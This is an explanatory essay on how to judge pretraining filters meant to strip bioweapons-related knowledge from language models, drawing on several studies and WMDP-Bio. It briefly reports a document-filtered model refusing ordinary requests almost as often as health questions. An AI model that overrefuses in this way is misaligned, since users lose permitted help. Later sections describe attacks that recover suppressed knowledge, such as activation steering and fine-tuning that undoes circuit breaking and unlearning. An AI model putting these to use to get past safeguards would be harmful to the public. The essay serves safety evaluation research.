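Like any labelled test set, the seed documents measure recall only for similar documents, so they should come from experts and sources that had no part in building the filter.

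## Judging a filter by the model trained on its output

A classifier that does better on labelled documents doesn't always make a better filter. Chen and colleagues, for example, tried adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet to their filter as a second stage. Sonnet had a higher F1 score on their test documents than their fine-tuned classifier did. Without Sonnet, the filter lowered the trained model's score on the weapons questions, but with Sonnet added, the filter slightly raised it.

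Besides the mismatch between real and synthetic documents, Chen and colleagues suspect that harm is too nuanced to define in a prompt, but that a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from labelled examples. The way they made the test documents supports the mismatch explanation. A version of Sonnet without refusal training wrote the harmful documents by answering WMDP questions, and the harmless ones were also Sonnet's exam answers. Sonnet was therefore sorting exam answers it had largely written itself, which is probably much easier than sorting forum posts and research papers.

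Chen and colleagues also trained models to assess the list of hazardous names that they ran alongside the fine-tuned classifier. The list didn't consistently improve the trade-off between removing weapons knowledge and keeping natural science, perhaps because the classifier had already caught most of the documents containing those names. The researchers also read samples of the flagged documents and found that the samples matched the target. This checked precision but could not have predicted how either addition would affect the model.

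### How large the reduction was

The filter that Chen and colleagues chose, the fine-tuned classifier alone, lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only accuracy above the 25% that guessing would give:

relative score = (accuracy with filtering − 25%) / (accuracy without filtering − 25%)

This gives 5.8 / 8.7, or 0.67, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over guessing, a drop of 2.9 percentage points.

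The margin is small, so modest errors in the accuracies have a large effect on the ratio. Chen and colleagues report each accuracy with an error of ±0.4 points, without stating what kind of error it is. If it is a standard error and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the relative score is:

0.67 × √((0.4 / 5.8)² + (0.4 / 8.7)²) = 0.055

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction would then be 22% to 44%, or 28% to 39% if ±0.4 is already a 95% margin.

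Both ranges may be too narrow. On a test of 1,273 questions, the size of WMDP-Bio, an accuracy of 33.7% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone. Getting that down to 0.4 would take about 14,000 questions, so the reported error probably leaves out some of the uncertainty about how the models would do on other questions. With independent errors of 1.3 points, the range would barely include zero reduction. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models answered the same questions and an unusually easy set would raise both scores. A second pair of training runs would show how much the result depends on chance in training.

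For prose and code, Chen and colleagues used a different scale, based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They divided the filtered model's perplexity by the unfiltered model's and subtracted the result from 2. A score of 0.95 on this scale means a 5% rise in perplexity, while on the multiple-choice scale it means losing 5% of the margin over guessing. Those two losses need not be equally bad, so the scores are useful for comparing filters on the same kind of test but not for comparing damage across different kinds.

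### Removing the shortcuts from a test

A model can do well on a multiple-choice exam without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. They also gave three other language models the answer choices without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. At least one of them, Llama 3.3, is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its reported training data ends before the test came out.

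To measure knowledge more directly, O'Brien and colleagues made two versions of the test. For the robust multiple-choice version, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the choices alone, which left 868. If the models had guessed independently, all three would have been right on about 20.

The other version is a fill-in (cloze) test. Researchers give the model the question without the list of choices, calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjust for length and count the most probable answer as its choice. The model therefore can't compare the options, and a longer answer has no built-in advantage. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that make sense only with the choices visible, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, and kept 1,076.

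The shortcuts had made filtering look less effective than it was. On all 1,273 questions, the main weak filter lowered the score from 52.79% to 41.16%, removing 42% of the margin over guessing. On the robust questions alone, it removed 51% of that margin.

### Similar scores from different filters

The table gives the scores on both versions of the test for each combination of filters that O'Brien and colleagues compared. Lower scores mean less proxy knowledge.

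| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Robust multiple choice | Fill-in | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 39.66% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.37% | 24.44% | 29.90% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist, then classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 30.38% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | Blocklist, then classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 30.50% |
| Blocklist, then classifier | Blocklist | 36.75% | 25.19% | 30.97% |

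All four filters lowered the average score by about nine or ten points, although in annealing the blocklist alone removed nearly twice as many documents as the blocklist with the classifier. The extra documents seem to have contributed little to proxy knowledge.

That doesn't mean any of the filters had high recall. Every document the blocklist cleared stayed in the corpus under all four filters, so they all share the blocklist's misses. If those misses account for much of the remaining hazardous knowledge, changing the second stage would barely affect the score.

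The scores are also too imprecise to rank the four filters. With 868 questions, chance alone gives each robust score a 95% margin of error of about three points either way, and each fill-in score a margin of about two and a half. The model with the best robust score among the four has the worst fill-in score. The unfiltered model's robust score also varies slightly within the paper, from 42.97% to 43.55%. Comparing the models question by question would be more sensitive, but telling such similar filters apart might still require several training runs for each.

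A more informative comparison would include a filter that removed far less text. O'Brien and colleagues released a model they had trained on data filtered at the higher classifier threshold of 0.5, but left it out of this comparison. If that model also scored about 30%, the case for the much lower threshold would be weak.

### How much knowledge the strong filter left

The strong filter, which uses the blocklist throughout, removed about 42% of the model's margin over guessing on the robust test (7.60 of 17.97 points). On the fill-in test it removed the whole margin, and the model scored slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The robust test result suggests that much of the proxy knowledge survived, while the fill-in result suggests that almost none did.

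Some of the remaining margin on the robust test probably comes from shortcuts. O'Brien and colleagues removed only the questions that all three models had guessed, so questions that one or two could guess remain. Based on the published scores, the three models would get 27% to 34% of the robust questions right without seeing them. The strongly filtered model scored 35.37%, which is barely higher. But it is much smaller than the other three and may be worse at using shortcuts, so they may not explain the whole margin.

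The fill-in test may instead understate what a model learned. A model could know a fact well enough to pick the right answer from a list but not well enough to assign the highest probability to its exact wording. A score at the level of guessing shows that the model can't produce the answers in this format, but it doesn't show that the model learned nothing.

The filtered models might also have done worse because filtering removed exam questions, leaving them less familiar with the format. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the unfiltered model and the main weakly filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the robust test, and the gap between them stayed at nearly ten points, which is good evidence that the filtered model had learned less biology.

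In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers with false information, expecting that training on the rewritten papers would further suppress the proxy knowledge. Fine-tuning the filtered models on these papers often raised their scores instead. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models use shortcuts in the test. A small rise after filtering, such as the one from Chen and colleagues' two-stage filter, therefore need not mean that the model learned more about the hazard.

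### Expressing the loss as wasted computation

Rathi and Radford found that their smaller unfiltered models did too poorly on medical exams to show whether filtering had any effect. They measured prediction error (loss) on medical papers instead, which changes smoothly even in small models. A loss is hard to interpret by itself, so they converted it into computation:

1. Train a filtered model and measure its loss on medical text.
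2. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and plot their loss against the computation used to train them, with both axes logarithmic.
3. Read off how much computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the filtered model's loss.

The loss-matched compute slowdown is then:

slowdown = computation used for the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

(The formula in the paper's appendix has this ratio upside down, but the paper's quoted numbers match the version above.) For models with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens gave a more than 7,000-fold slowdown, and removing documents gave about a 30-fold slowdown.

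Fairly modest differences in loss can produce large slowdowns, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. Suppose loss is proportional to computation to the power of −0.05, an exponent chosen for illustration. A filter that raised the loss by 19% would then cause a slowdown of about 30 times, and one that raised it by 56% would cause a slowdown of about 7,000 times. Token filtering did much better than document filtering whether measured by loss or by slowdown, but the fact that its slowdown was over 200 times as large doesn't mean it removed 200 times as much knowledge.

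The figure of 7,000 also probably depends on extrapolation. Rathi and Radford increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, so computation grew with roughly the square of the number of parameters. Their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) would have used about 900 times as much computation as their smallest (61 million). An unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's computation would be smaller than any they trained.

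Measuring loss also favours loss masking, which stops the model from training on the task that loss measures. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this, which is one reason they also used exams and open-ended health questions. On the Indian medical exam, the models scored near guessing with either kind of filtering, so the scores couldn't show which filter had removed more. The difference appeared in the open-ended answers, whose quality fell much more with token filtering than with document filtering.

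### When F1 predicts the result

Rathi and Radford's document classifier had a higher F1 score than their token classifier but made a worse filter. This can happen because one score counts documents and the other counts tokens. For example, a collection might have 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, with ten that are half medical and 90 that contain 50 medical tokens each. A perfect document classifier would label only the first ten medical, for an F1 score of 1. Removing those ten would take out 5,000 medical tokens and 5,000 harmless ones, and leave 4,500 medical tokens in the other documents. Counted in tokens, the filter's recall would be 53%, its precision 50% and its F1 score 0.51. A token classifier with an F1 score of 0.89 would make a much better filter for this collection.

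Token classifiers with higher F1 scores did filter better. Their scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 on documents from FineWeb-Edu, the corpus being filtered, whereas Chen and colleagues tested only on synthetic documents. The two studies are consistent if F1 predicts a filter's effect only when the classifiers sort the same units and the test documents resemble the corpus. This is a conjecture based on two studies, but testing it with small models would take fairly little compute.

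### Changes in behaviour

Filtering can also affect how well a developer can control the finished model, which counting documents would not reveal. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests, as a stand-in for refusing questions about weapons. When tested on new questions, the model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable increase in other refusals. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

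Results for toxic text are less encouraging. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on text filtered for toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to attack after safety training than models trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without special knowledge. If so, raising a toxicity filter's recall could make the model worse.

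### What a model's score leaves out

A developer gets these results only after training the model. Each full training run by O'Brien and colleagues used 128 high-end graphics processors for about five days, and the contract for all the project's pretraining runs cost $476,000. Those models are small by current standards. Developers of the largest models can't train dozens of full-size versions to choose a threshold, so they must rely on smaller trial models.

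A trial model has to be good enough at the subject without filtering for any loss from filtering to be measurable. O'Brien and colleagues kept training until their unfiltered model scored above 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test. Maiwald and colleagues tested protein models of five sizes and found that filtering significantly reduced the ability to predict the effects of viral mutations only in the two largest, so a trial using only the smaller models could have missed the effect.

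WMDP-Bio is also only an indirect measure, since it tests factual knowledge, while carrying out an attack would take practical skills that no multiple-choice exam can test. Its questions are also closely connected to the filter, because O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist from proxy papers in a collection that includes the questions' sources. The test's creators did not publish which question came from which paper, so nobody else can separate the source papers from the rest. A filter built from this collection may do better on WMDP-Bio than on hazards the collection doesn't cover. It would be fairer to build the filter from papers on some topics and test the model on others.

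Even an accurate score doesn't show which documents got through. A filtered model might answer a question correctly because 50 relevant documents survived, or only one, or because it worked out the answer from general biology or guessed. Counting how often the fact behind each question still appears in the filtered data would help to separate these cases. If the model did best on questions whose facts appear often, the developer should look for leaks. If it did equally well on questions whose facts never appear, a better filter might not help.

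### Looking for hidden knowledge

A low score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the tester failed to bring it out. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried several attacks on their models. One put 16 worked examples in the prompt. Another altered the model's internal activity, using changes tuned on 32 held-out questions. This second attack worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on the fill-in ones, and the researchers suspect that it taught the models test-taking tricks. They note that such attacks give only a lower bound on what a more capable attacker might achieve.

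Low scores can also mislead in models of biological sequences. Developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, left some viral genomes out of its training data. Scale AI, which worked with several universities and safety groups on a test called BioRiskEval, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in such a model's hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it. A filter could therefore look more effective than it is if researchers examine only the model's normal output.

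Fine-tuning is a useful diagnostic because exposing knowledge a model already has takes much less training than teaching it something new. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with one that had learned medicine and then gone through RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on unwanted text. Before fine-tuning, the unlearned model's loss on medical text was about three times that of the model trained with token removal, so unlearning would have seemed to remove more if judged by starting loss alone.

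The unlearned model's loss then fell steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens as the unlearned model to catch up with an unfiltered model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. This suggests that document filtering had left much medical knowledge in place, or at least enough to make relearning easy.

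Fine-tuning on unrelated text is an even cleaner check, since it can't teach the model hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, and the filtered models' scores did not rise. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activity on harmful text, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning, so those models must still have had the knowledge.

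Results from fine-tuning on hazardous text are harder to interpret, because the model can learn the answers during fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for two passes through the proxy papers, which include sources of the test questions. A rise in the score could therefore come from recovered knowledge or new learning. The speed of the rise helps to distinguish the two, as would fine-tuning on one set of facts and testing on another. The distinction matters less when deciding whether to release an open-weight model, because an attacker with the papers could use the model either way.

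Supplying the missing facts in the prompt tests whether the model can use them. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of proxy papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, so filtering had removed facts but not the ability to understand them.

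That is a reassuring sign that the models kept harmless biology, but it makes their low scores weaker evidence of safety. A model connected to a search engine may find the same facts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search engine could also find them directly, so the model may add little. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt containing the answer.

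### Testing one model or two

A capability test on a finished model can show whether it seems safe to release, but a developer also needs results from an unfiltered model to show what the filter contributed. A low score might be due to a small model, a short training run or a test that is too hard, and a high score might have been even higher without the filter. OpenAI did not report results from an unfiltered model for its open-weight models.

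Companies may have such comparisons without publishing them. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes a researcher who thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies have the resources for this work but keep pretraining details private because of competition and copyright risk. Five days later, Anthropic published the study by Chen and colleagues, which includes paired models and a stated threshold but not the number of documents removed.

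Anthropic has since called filtering "a blunt instrument" that produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, so also getting an unfiltered version requires a second training run. Gradient masking confines the unwanted knowledge to a removable part of the model, so a single run produces one version with the knowledge and one without it. The version with the knowledge isn't identical to an ordinary unfiltered model, but a developer could use it to check that a test detects the capability before relying on a low score from the other version.
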